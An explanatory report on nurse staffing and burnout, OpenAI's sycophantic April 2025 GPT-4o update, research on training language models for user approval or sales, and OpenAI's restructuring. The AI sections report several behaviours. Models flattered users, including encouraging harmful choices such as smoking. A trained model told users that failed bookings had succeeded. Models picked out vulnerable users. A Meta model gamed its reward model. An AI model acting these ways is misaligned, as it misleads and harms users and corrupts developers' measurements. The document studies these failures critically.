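The nurses in Pennsylvania also answered a standard questionnaire on emotional exhaustion, the main component of burnout, and 43% scored above the published norm for health workers. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 23% higher odds of a high score and 15% higher odds of job dissatisfaction. Aiken and colleagues concluded that nurses with eight patients were 2.29 times as likely to be burnt out as nurses with four. That overstates the result, because 2.29 is a ratio of odds. If 35% of nurses with four patients were burnt out, an odds ratio of 2.29 would mean that about 55% of nurses with eight patients were, which is 1.6 times the share.

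Among nurses who were both burnt out and dissatisfied, 43% intended to leave within a year, against 11% of those who were neither. Nobody checked how many actually left. These findings come from one survey, which about half of the nurses answered, and exhausted nurses may remember their workload as heavier than it was. Averaging the workload across each hospital reduces that problem. The link between workload and burnout is plausible and fairly large, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on deaths, which came from official records.

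Resignations and sickness can make a nursing shortage worse. When Mid Staffordshire's board saw its review in 2008, it blamed the lack of nurses partly on unexpected sickness. Francis thought the stress of understaffing was the more likely cause of the sickness. Both can be true, since each nurse who is off sick leaves more patients to the others.

Studies of private equity purchases measure jobs and wages but not burnout, so any effect on burnout is an inference. The hospitals in the 2025 *Annals* paper ended up with 11.6% fewer employees than others. If the gap was the same for nurses, a nurse with five patients would have had about 5.7, and on the Pennsylvania figures the odds of burnout would be about 15% higher. Loss of autonomy is better documented in a single case, Health Management Associates, where doctors could lose their jobs for overriding software. The evidence there covers what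 managers did but not how many doctors burnt out.

Some doctors object to the word burnout. Jonathan Shay, an American psychiatrist, developed the idea of moral injury in the 1990s from his work with Vietnam veterans, whose lasting damage came from a betrayal of what they believed was right. In 2018 Wendy Dean and Simon Talbot, two American doctors, argued that moral injury described medicine better than burnout did. In their view, burnout suggests that the worker has run out of strength, which leads to remedies such as rest and resilience training. Moral injury occurs when clinicians know what a patient needs but cannot provide it because of constraints they do not control, so the remedy is to change the constraints.

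Two nurses might finish a week equally tired, one after a flood that filled the ward and brought everybody in to help, the other after leaving patients in soiled sheets because there was nobody to change them. They would score the same on an exhaustion questionnaire, but Dean and Talbot would say that only the second had suffered moral injury. Staff at Mid Staffordshire feared losing their professional registration because the care was unsafe, which is close to what Dean and Talbot mean. The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy but hard to test, because a nurse with too many patients is likely to be both exhausted and ashamed, and researchers cannot easily tell from a questionnaire which came first.

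### Objections to fixed ratios

The most obvious objection is cost. A ward of 24 patients needs four nurses at a time at a ratio of one to six, and six nurses at one to four, which is 50% more. In Queensland the state paid for the extra nurses and also received the benefit. A private hospital or an English trust with a fixed budget would have to find the money first, perhaps by cutting assistants, porters or cleaners, whose work would then fall to the nurses. Lower turnover saves money, but how much is uncertain. Aiken and colleagues cite a cost of $42,000 to replace a general ward nurse and $64,000 to replace a specialist, in prices from about the year 2000.

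A ratio law also cannot supply the nurses it requires. Mid Staffordshire had filled ten of 79 posts, with another 41 recruits waiting to start, which shows how slowly a hospital can hire even after it has found the money. Under a strict ratio the trust would have had to close beds, and patients who could not get one would have waited in an emergency department, where delay is also dangerous. Supporters of ratios reply that decent workloads bring nurses back and stop others from leaving. The Pennsylvania survey supports this, but its evidence is only what nurses said they intended to do.

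The number chosen for a minimum ratio is a compromise. When California set its ratios, which began at six patients per nurse on general wards and were to fall to five, interested groups had proposed anything from three to ten, and hospital groups favoured ten. The Pennsylvania study found no point between four and eight patients per nurse at which the danger suddenly increased, so the research does not show that four is safe and five is not. A fixed ratio still creates a pass mark. With a limit of four patients per nurse, a 25th patient puts a ward with six nurses in breach, even if that patient is recovering well, and the rule requires the same six nurses for 24 frail, confused patients as for 24 healthy ones.

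Staffing by need would meet this objection, since a hospital could assess each patient and assign nurses accordingly. But the managers who make the assessment may also have to save money. At Mid Staffordshire in 2006, every department assessed the risks of losing staff, and these assessments allowed cuts on wards that were already short of staff. QUT's *Minimum nurse-to-patient ratios policy saves lives and lowers costs* quotes McHugh calling minimum staffing "a simple but effective public safety measure", and its simplicity is a large part of the case for it. A ratio is cruder than a good assessment, but any nurse on the ward can check it by counting, and a hospital can still assess need and add nurses above the minimum.

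## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: training on user approval

Unlike Mid Staffordshire's board, which cut nursing posts with very little information about how the cuts would affect patients, OpenAI had plenty of test results when it decided in April 2025 to release an update to GPT-4o, then the AI model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Most of the results were good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

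ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem. On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which says the model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the updated model endorsing harmful statements. Most of what follows about the update comes from OpenAI's own accounts, which are good evidence of the mistakes the company admits but not of anything it left out.

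### How clicks became part of the reward

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score is called the reward signal. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and the weight of each one affects how the model behaves.

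The April update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This was a reasonable idea, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how ChatGPT used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

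A hypothetical example shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose a user asks about leaving a steady job for a risky business. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. They tie at one third. If two changes each shift 20% of the weight to approval, the candid answer still wins after either change alone, but the flattering answer wins after both.

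OpenAI did not publish the actual weights in either account, and the accounts differ slightly about the clicks. In the first, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of training and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it called the clicks an additional signal that the update introduced. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way. It wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, so it is fair to say that training on approval contributed to the failure, but not that it was the sole cause.

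### Good results and uneasy testers

Before a release, OpenAI tested the new model's personality and its answers to questions on subjects such as maths and coding. Its safety tests focused on people who might misuse the model. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use with those of other users. The test questions and the A/B test both gave generally good results.

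The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks and then counted thumbs-up clicks to see whether it had improved. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on that count. OpenAI later concluded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", reported that the update felt slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

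OpenAI gave the testers' impressions less weight than the figures and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The testers do not seem to have faced any pressure to change their minds, unlike the emergency doctors at Health Management Associates, whose managers pressed them to match a scorecard.

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. A company that stopped every release because somebody disliked its tone would release very little, and OpenAI had put out five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. But delaying this one by a week or two to find out what the testers had noticed would probably have done little harm.

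OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April and monitored how people used it over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, which quickly reduced some of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. People therefore used the faulty model for up to five days. Neither account includes an estimate of how many of them received dangerous advice or acted on it.

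### The promised changes

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In its first account, it had promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities.

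The commitment to block releases matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong. New tests for sycophancy help with a known fault, but nobody may have written a test for the next one. However, outsiders will find the commitment hard to check, since OpenAI decides for itself whether a tester's unease is serious enough to block a release.

Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than an immediate click, because some people who follow bad advice will regret it by the time they are asked. But it still measures approval, and a person whose chatbot has agreed with them for a year may be very satisfied with it.

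### What OpenAI says about engagement

An engagement metric measures how much people use a product, for example how long they stay or how often they come back. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, which it described as rare.

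In the same statement, OpenAI says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return rate is also an engagement metric, though a better one than time spent. It rightly counts someone who gets a good answer in two minutes and returns the next day as a success, but it also counts someone who returns every night because the chatbot always takes their side.

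OpenAI argues that its interests match its users', since people who get real help will want to keep subscribing. This is plausible when someone wants a spreadsheet fixed, because they will notice if it still doesn't work. It is less convincing for advice about a marriage or an illness, where the user may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

OpenAI has not said that it trains its models on return rates. But it compares usage patterns in A/B tests, so they can influence which version it releases. A company that made ten versions of a model and always released the one that brought people back most often would gradually select for engagement, even if no reward signal measured it. In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for A/B tests. The purchase suggests that OpenAI takes such testing seriously, but it does not show which results decide a release.

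### Experiments on training for approval and sales

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot rerun the GPT-4o update, but they can train smaller models on the approval of simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), published several months before the update. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to get a thumbs-up from users played by other AI models. When a booking failed, the model learned to tell the user that it had succeeded. In conversations about problems such as drug use, it learned to encourage people who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to identify them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy.

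*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports similar effects from commercial goals other than approval. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and instructed them to remain truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a variation called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the results for harmful content, and human reviewers agreed with 88 of the 100 verdicts they examined.

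The table gives the share of messages with each kind of harmful content before and after training with text feedback.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
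| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts increased the most, nearly tripling. In one example, the original article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. Llama's posts became more accurate, even though they also won more votes from the audience.

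El and Zou's best-known figures make the pattern look clearer than it is. They report a 6.3% rise in sales alongside 14% more deceptive marketing, but the 14% is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or from about 23 to 27 across 1,024 test products. They also pair a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but these figures come from different models. The gain is from Llama trained with text feedback, while the disinformation is from Qwen trained without it, which gained 2.4 points in vote share. The matching rise in disinformation for Llama is 26.2%, so the conclusion about elections still holds.

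The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the simulated people's biographies with facts such as age and income, populism and misrepresentation still rose, by 19% and 18% on average. Disinformation in election messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The results suggest that training a model to win over an audience often makes it exaggerate, but causes more serious dishonesty only in some settings.

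In a test, real people chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This supports the idea that simulated audiences can teach a model what persuades people. It does not show that real customers would keep rewarding false claims, since they could return a plastic case that was described as silicone. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise fabrication in ways their simulated ones could not.

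One might hope that larger models, with more safety training to draw on, would resist this kind of pressure. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested this with 11 open models, ranging from half a billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Half of the simulated users gave good ratings to answers that pleased them in the short term, and the other half preferred sound advice. The researchers measured harm as a gap:

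harm gap = harmful behaviour towards easily pleased users − harmful behaviour towards the others

They measured the correlation between this gap and model size in three settings, on a scale from −1 to +1. Larger models tended to have smaller gaps when acting as a life coach (−0.84), but bigger gaps when people asked a general chatbot about trying something harmful (+0.81) or asked it political questions (+0.72). In an example from the second setting, a 23-year-old aspiring fashion model asked about taking up smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot replied that they would be "a fool not to try".

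Further tests linked the reversal to the role the model was playing and to how it could tell which users were easy to please. As a life coach, the model received an explicit description of the user's character. In the other two settings, it had to infer from the wording of a message what the user wanted to hear, which larger models are probably better at. Encouragingly, several larger models in the life coach setting earned high approval while doing little harm. People rate tone and attention as well as agreement, so a model can please them without endorsing a bad idea.

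The training method also affects how well a model's earlier safety training protects it. Eshuijs and colleagues used a method that reinforces only answers the model already gives fairly often, and safety training makes harmful answers rare. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated of every 160 conversations, so a rare harmful answer could enter the training data if a user liked it. A company with hundreds of millions of conversations could find many such answers, although it could also afford to filter them.

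These models are all far smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots, and the users were simulated. The experiments show that training on approval or sales can produce harmful behaviour and that ordinary safety tests can miss it. They cannot establish how often this happens in a product, where companies mix many reward signals, filter the data and watch for complaints.

### Engagement training in real products

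The clearest public account of a product trained for engagement is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). It describes how the company trained the AI characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, and produced 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. It tested each new version on real users for a week.

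The researchers measured breadth, how regularly the average user engaged during the week, and depth, how much people engaged when they did. The best results were gains of 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth over the previous version. The training reward was the score from a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people will find more engaging, rather than the engagement figures themselves. The researchers trained this reward model mainly on the judgements of paid reviewers.

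Meta had also planned to use predicted thumbs-up clicks as a reward but found them unsuitable. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained on clicks would learn to flatter. Nie and colleagues write that this reproduced the problem OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Clicks also favoured long answers over short clarifying questions. Meta used predicted clicks only to help select training examples. Two companies have now reported the same weakness in this signal, so the GPT-4o update was probably not a one-off accident.

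The twelfth version shows that a reward can fail even as a guide to engagement. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but depth fell by 2.9% among real users. The model had learned to raise its reward score instead of giving answers people liked, and it also used far more emojis. Meta then kept this win rate below 65%, and engagement grew again. Meta did not design that limit to protect users.

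It is unclear whether those people were better off. Meta ran safety checks at several stages, but the report gives no results on loneliness, sleep or wellbeing. Over the 15 versions, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Many users would welcome both changes, but they could also mean that the characters became less willing to tell people things they did not want to hear. These figures are not enough to tell whether that happened.

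Developers can train a model on user behaviour without rewarding engagement alone. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a wellbeing system trained on real users' behaviour, whose developers never rewarded retention by itself. They combined retention with signs that the conversations were working as therapy should, and they would have stopped the experiment if distress or complaints had risen. The researchers acknowledge that a company that wanted only engagement could use the same method.

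### Evidence of harm to users

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice and found that those who used social chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots at the second survey, earlier use had no separate link with later wellbeing once the researchers accounted for current use. The link between heavier use and lower wellbeing therefore rests on measurements taken at the same time, and it may exist because lonely people turn to chatbots more.

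Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem with a randomised trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day, and installed software that blocked more than 30 such products. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The two-week group also met more people in person, but their mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

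Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. This later figure is less reliable because only 442 people answered that survey, about 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, and people who have just given something up may want to believe it helped.

Sycophancy probably explains little of this trial's result. 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often to get things done, and some said that during the break they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the chatbot. A candid assistant could replace those conversations just as easily. The trial measured the effect of using AI assistants at all. Measuring the harm done by training on approval would require a trial that compares a model trained that way with one that was not.

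A chatbot's purpose may matter too. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to support students' wellbeing. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, slightly faster among students with the app. The effect was even smaller than in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. The app encouraged students to do things with other people, such as thanking someone, and the researchers suspect this helped.

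Average effects this small could still hide serious harm to a few people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users had become increasingly detached from reality. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as otherwise. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who are already deeply involved may both have longer conversations and prompt such messages. But if a company rewarded a model for keeping conversations going, the reward could favour such messages.

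*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models for users' wellbeing, describes how ordinary kindness can contribute to delusions. A frightened user explains a strange belief, the chatbot responds warmly without questioning it, and the user takes the warmth as confirmation. Someone who rates that reply alone may find it caring, because the harm builds up over many such replies. This account fits the reports of delusional users, but it relies on what users and their families remember and cannot show how common such cases are.

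### The lawsuits

In June 2026 Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI over alleged safety risks of ChatGPT. On 14 October Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in state court. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that British Columbia had sued in September and that there are dozens of private suits.

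The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to gain people's trust, then abused it. They say that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, and in some cases helped users plan violent attacks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds the claim that the agreeable design encouraged people to spend more time with the chatbot. The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values.

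OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. The reply does not address the allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to hold people's attention. On that point, the company had said earlier that it does not measure success by time spent.

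The states' allegations combine two claims that need different evidence. OpenAI's accounts support the claim that training on approval made one version of ChatGPT too agreeable for a few days in April 2025. They do not show that the company wanted this result, and its rapid withdrawal of that version suggests that it did not. The claim that ChatGPT's design led particular people to harm themselves or others requires evidence about each person, including what else was happening in their life.

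The states may not need to prove the second claim in every case, because they are suing under consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. They have used this approach before. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If any suit gets far enough for the states to obtain internal documents, they could learn how much weight OpenAI has given to approval clicks and return rates when training its models and choosing which to release.

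## OpenAI's restructuring and the law of hospital conversions

In May 2025, about a week after it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control of its business. Opponents of the plan had relied partly on precedents from American health care, where many nonprofits became for-profit companies in the 1990s. OpenAI's lawyers replied that those precedents did not apply.

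### What happens to a charity's money in a conversion

By law, a nonprofit must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can go to court to protect those assets. OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general therefore represents "all of humanity" in the nonprofit's affairs, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

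A charity cannot easily change its purpose, even to another good one. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which OpenAI's opponents sent to California's attorney general, cites a 1977 case about the Queen of Angels Hospital. A California court ruled that the corporation that had run the hospital could not use its assets to fund medical clinics, writing that "the issue is not the desirability of the new use".

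If a nonprofit could simply become a company, its new shareholders would receive wealth that donations and tax exemptions had helped to build. When nonprofit health organisations converted in the 1990s, California's regulators required them to give the full value of their charitable assets to independent foundations. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary that decade. It then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. One of them, The California Endowment, pays for health programmes in the state.

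Payment in stock protects a charity against a low valuation. Suppose a nonprofit insurer is worth $3 billion, but an appraiser hired by its managers values it at $2 billion. If the new company pays a foundation $2 billion in cash, the company's shareholders gain $1 billion at the charity's expense. If the foundation receives all the shares instead, it loses nothing from the low appraisal, because it can later sell the shares for what they are worth. Managers who expect to own part of the new company have a reason to prefer cash and a low appraisal.

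A foundation of this kind receives money in exchange for giving up the business. That works fairly well for a health insurer, because a foundation can pay for clinics and vaccinations without selling insurance. It suits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI's charitable purpose concerns the technology it builds. A rich foundation could fund research on AI safety, but it could not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

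### Hospital partnerships and OpenAI's 2019 structure

A nonprofit can also bring in investors without converting, and two hospital cases limit how it can do so. In *Redlands Surgical Services* (1999), the US Tax Court denied tax exemption to a hospital affiliate in California that had formed a partnership with a for-profit surgery company, because the affiliate had given up effective control. In *St. David's* (2003), a Texas charity had put its hospitals into a partnership with HCA, the chain that later bought Mission Hospital. A federal appeals court held that the charity's exemption depended on whether it had kept control, and sent the case back for trial. A jury later sided with the charity.

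The reasoning is that caring for the poor will sometimes conflict with making a profit, and whoever controls the hospital decides which comes first. If investors control it, the tax exemption subsidises them. The courts therefore looked at both the contract and who ran the business in practice.

In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff, research and computing resources into a new company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The petition argues that the transfer avoided clear illegality only because the board kept control, and it cites the two hospital cases for this rule. OpenAI's structure met the same test as the hospital partnerships, at least on paper, though it may not have been copied directly from them.

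The board tried to use its control in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, and OpenAI's staff threatened to act against the company, and Altman was back within days. Several directors who had opposed him resigned. The petitioners concluded that the nonprofit no longer had effective control. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that virtually all employees had supported Altman and that the board had since added five independent directors and stricter rules on conflicts of interest.

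The petitioners have the slightly better argument. Many employees held a financial stake in the company, but they may also have sincerely believed in Altman, and either motive would have led them to threaten to leave. Any board, including a hospital's, would struggle to hold out if nearly all the staff did so. Still, if a board cannot use a power when the staff and the main investor object, that power is a weak safeguard against them.

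### From the December 2024 plan to the reply

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to run its business. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would receive shares and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Under Delaware law, only sizeable shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting that balance. Attorneys general had power over OpenAI through the nonprofit, so the plan would have left almost no one to act for the public.

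OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly to raise money. It lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, and investors who put in $6.6 billion that October could turn their investment into debt if the company did not restructure within two years. OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had turned it down because its existing structure did not offer them ordinary shares.

The petition, dated 9 April 2025, came from leaders of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups. They asked the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the restructuring, have the charity's assets valued and transfer them to independent nonprofits, as regulators had done with the health insurers. They wanted the assets valued at $97.4 billion or more, because a group led by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who ran a rival AI company, had offered that much for them in February.

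On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, following talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Ten days later its lawyers argued that the health care analogy "misses the mark" because the nonprofit was not converting or giving up control, so there was nothing to pay out to an independent foundation. They added that the 1990s actions had relied on a statute covering nonprofits that operate or control health facilities.

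The argument about control is strong, because a foundation created in a conversion compensates the public for losing the charity, and here the charity would remain. But it depends on the nonprofit having real control, which the petitioners doubted. The argument about the statute mattered little, because Bonta obtained binding terms under California's general law on charities, without any health care statute.

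People from the health conversions were on both sides. The head of The California Endowment signed the petition, while its former chief executive, Robert Ross, joined a commission OpenAI set up to advise its nonprofit.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection after a review of more than a year, and Bonta said his office would not oppose the plan in court, according to Fortune (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company.

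The table draws on the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes former OpenAI employee Page Hedley.

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the whole business | None beyond its shares | Appoints directors and can veto safety decisions |
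| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% (reported), plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion (reported), or 9% to 19% | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

Under a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. For example, if a delay to fix a dangerous model would cost $2 billion, they must ignore that cost. On other matters, they can balance profit against the mission as usual.

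The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a member. Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management. OpenAI must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission. Both parties accept the authority of the San Francisco Superior Court over disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both agree in writing.

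If the directors class a fault as a question of product quality rather than safety, they may weigh it against revenue. Staff could easily have seen GPT-4o's sycophancy, for example, as a problem of tone. The memorandum partly guards against this by treating every decision of the safety committee as a safety matter, so the committee can bring an issue under the stricter rule by taking it up.

### How critics and OpenAI judged the deal

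The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, praised the new structure and acknowledged that the plan had changed in talks with the two states. Jennings said the company had committed to "primacy for safety and security". Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the December plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

Its main worry was that the two boards had the same members, with one exception. A nonprofit's power to replace the company's directors gives it little control over them if they also run the nonprofit. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, called the control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. That goes a little far, since the board did dismiss Altman, but the episode supports his point that the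 control did not last.

Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Removal over the Foundation's opposition is therefore unlikely while it keeps that stake, but would become easier if new share issues diluted the stake.

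It is harder to judge whether the 26% is a fair price, because OpenAI has not published its old profit caps. Suppose the company eventually pays out $500 billion. The nonprofit would get $130 billion under the new terms and only $10 billion under the old ones, if its share below the caps was 2%. Now suppose the company pays out $5 trillion and the caps were reached at $1 trillion. The nonprofit would get just over $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. With these invented figures, the old terms are worth more on average if the chance of the larger outcome is above about 4%.

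The Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Not For Private Gain fears that this condition rewards speed over caution. The incentive is probably weak at first, because a tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year, and one delayed model would hardly affect that. It would be stronger if the price were just below the threshold near the deadline.

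### Developments in 2026

In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over OpenAI's shift away from its original form (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict removed a threat to the new structure, but the jury was not asked whether OpenAI was keeping its promises to the two states. In June a federal judge dismissed a separate suit in which Musk's company xAI had accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets (Stempel 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*).

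OpenAI also began preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed confidential paperwork on 8 June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), when investors valued it at $852 billion. In August its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner. In a September interview, Altman ruled out listing in 2026, citing work on safety and alignment (summarised in Stan (2026), *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). In November the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson (2026), *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

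Altman's reason fits the commitment to put safety first, but the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI is honouring it. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, had reported in August that the company's losses were widening and that its rival Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue. A company in that position might delay a share sale even without safety concerns.

The memorandum does not forbid a listing, and the nonprofit's right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake. A listing would bring in shareholders who watch quarterly results, which could add to the pressure on directors. It would also force OpenAI to publish audited accounts. Massachusetts could not get Steward's full accounts even by fining it, so this would help anyone trying to supervise the company.

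Some of the commitments are easy to test, such as the requirement that the nonprofit have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board by 28 October 2026. The most important one, the safety committee's oversight, is not easy to test because the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish the committee's decisions. A committee that quietly made the company fix its models could look the same from outside as one that approved everything. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October cannot enforce these terms, because only California and Delaware obtained them.

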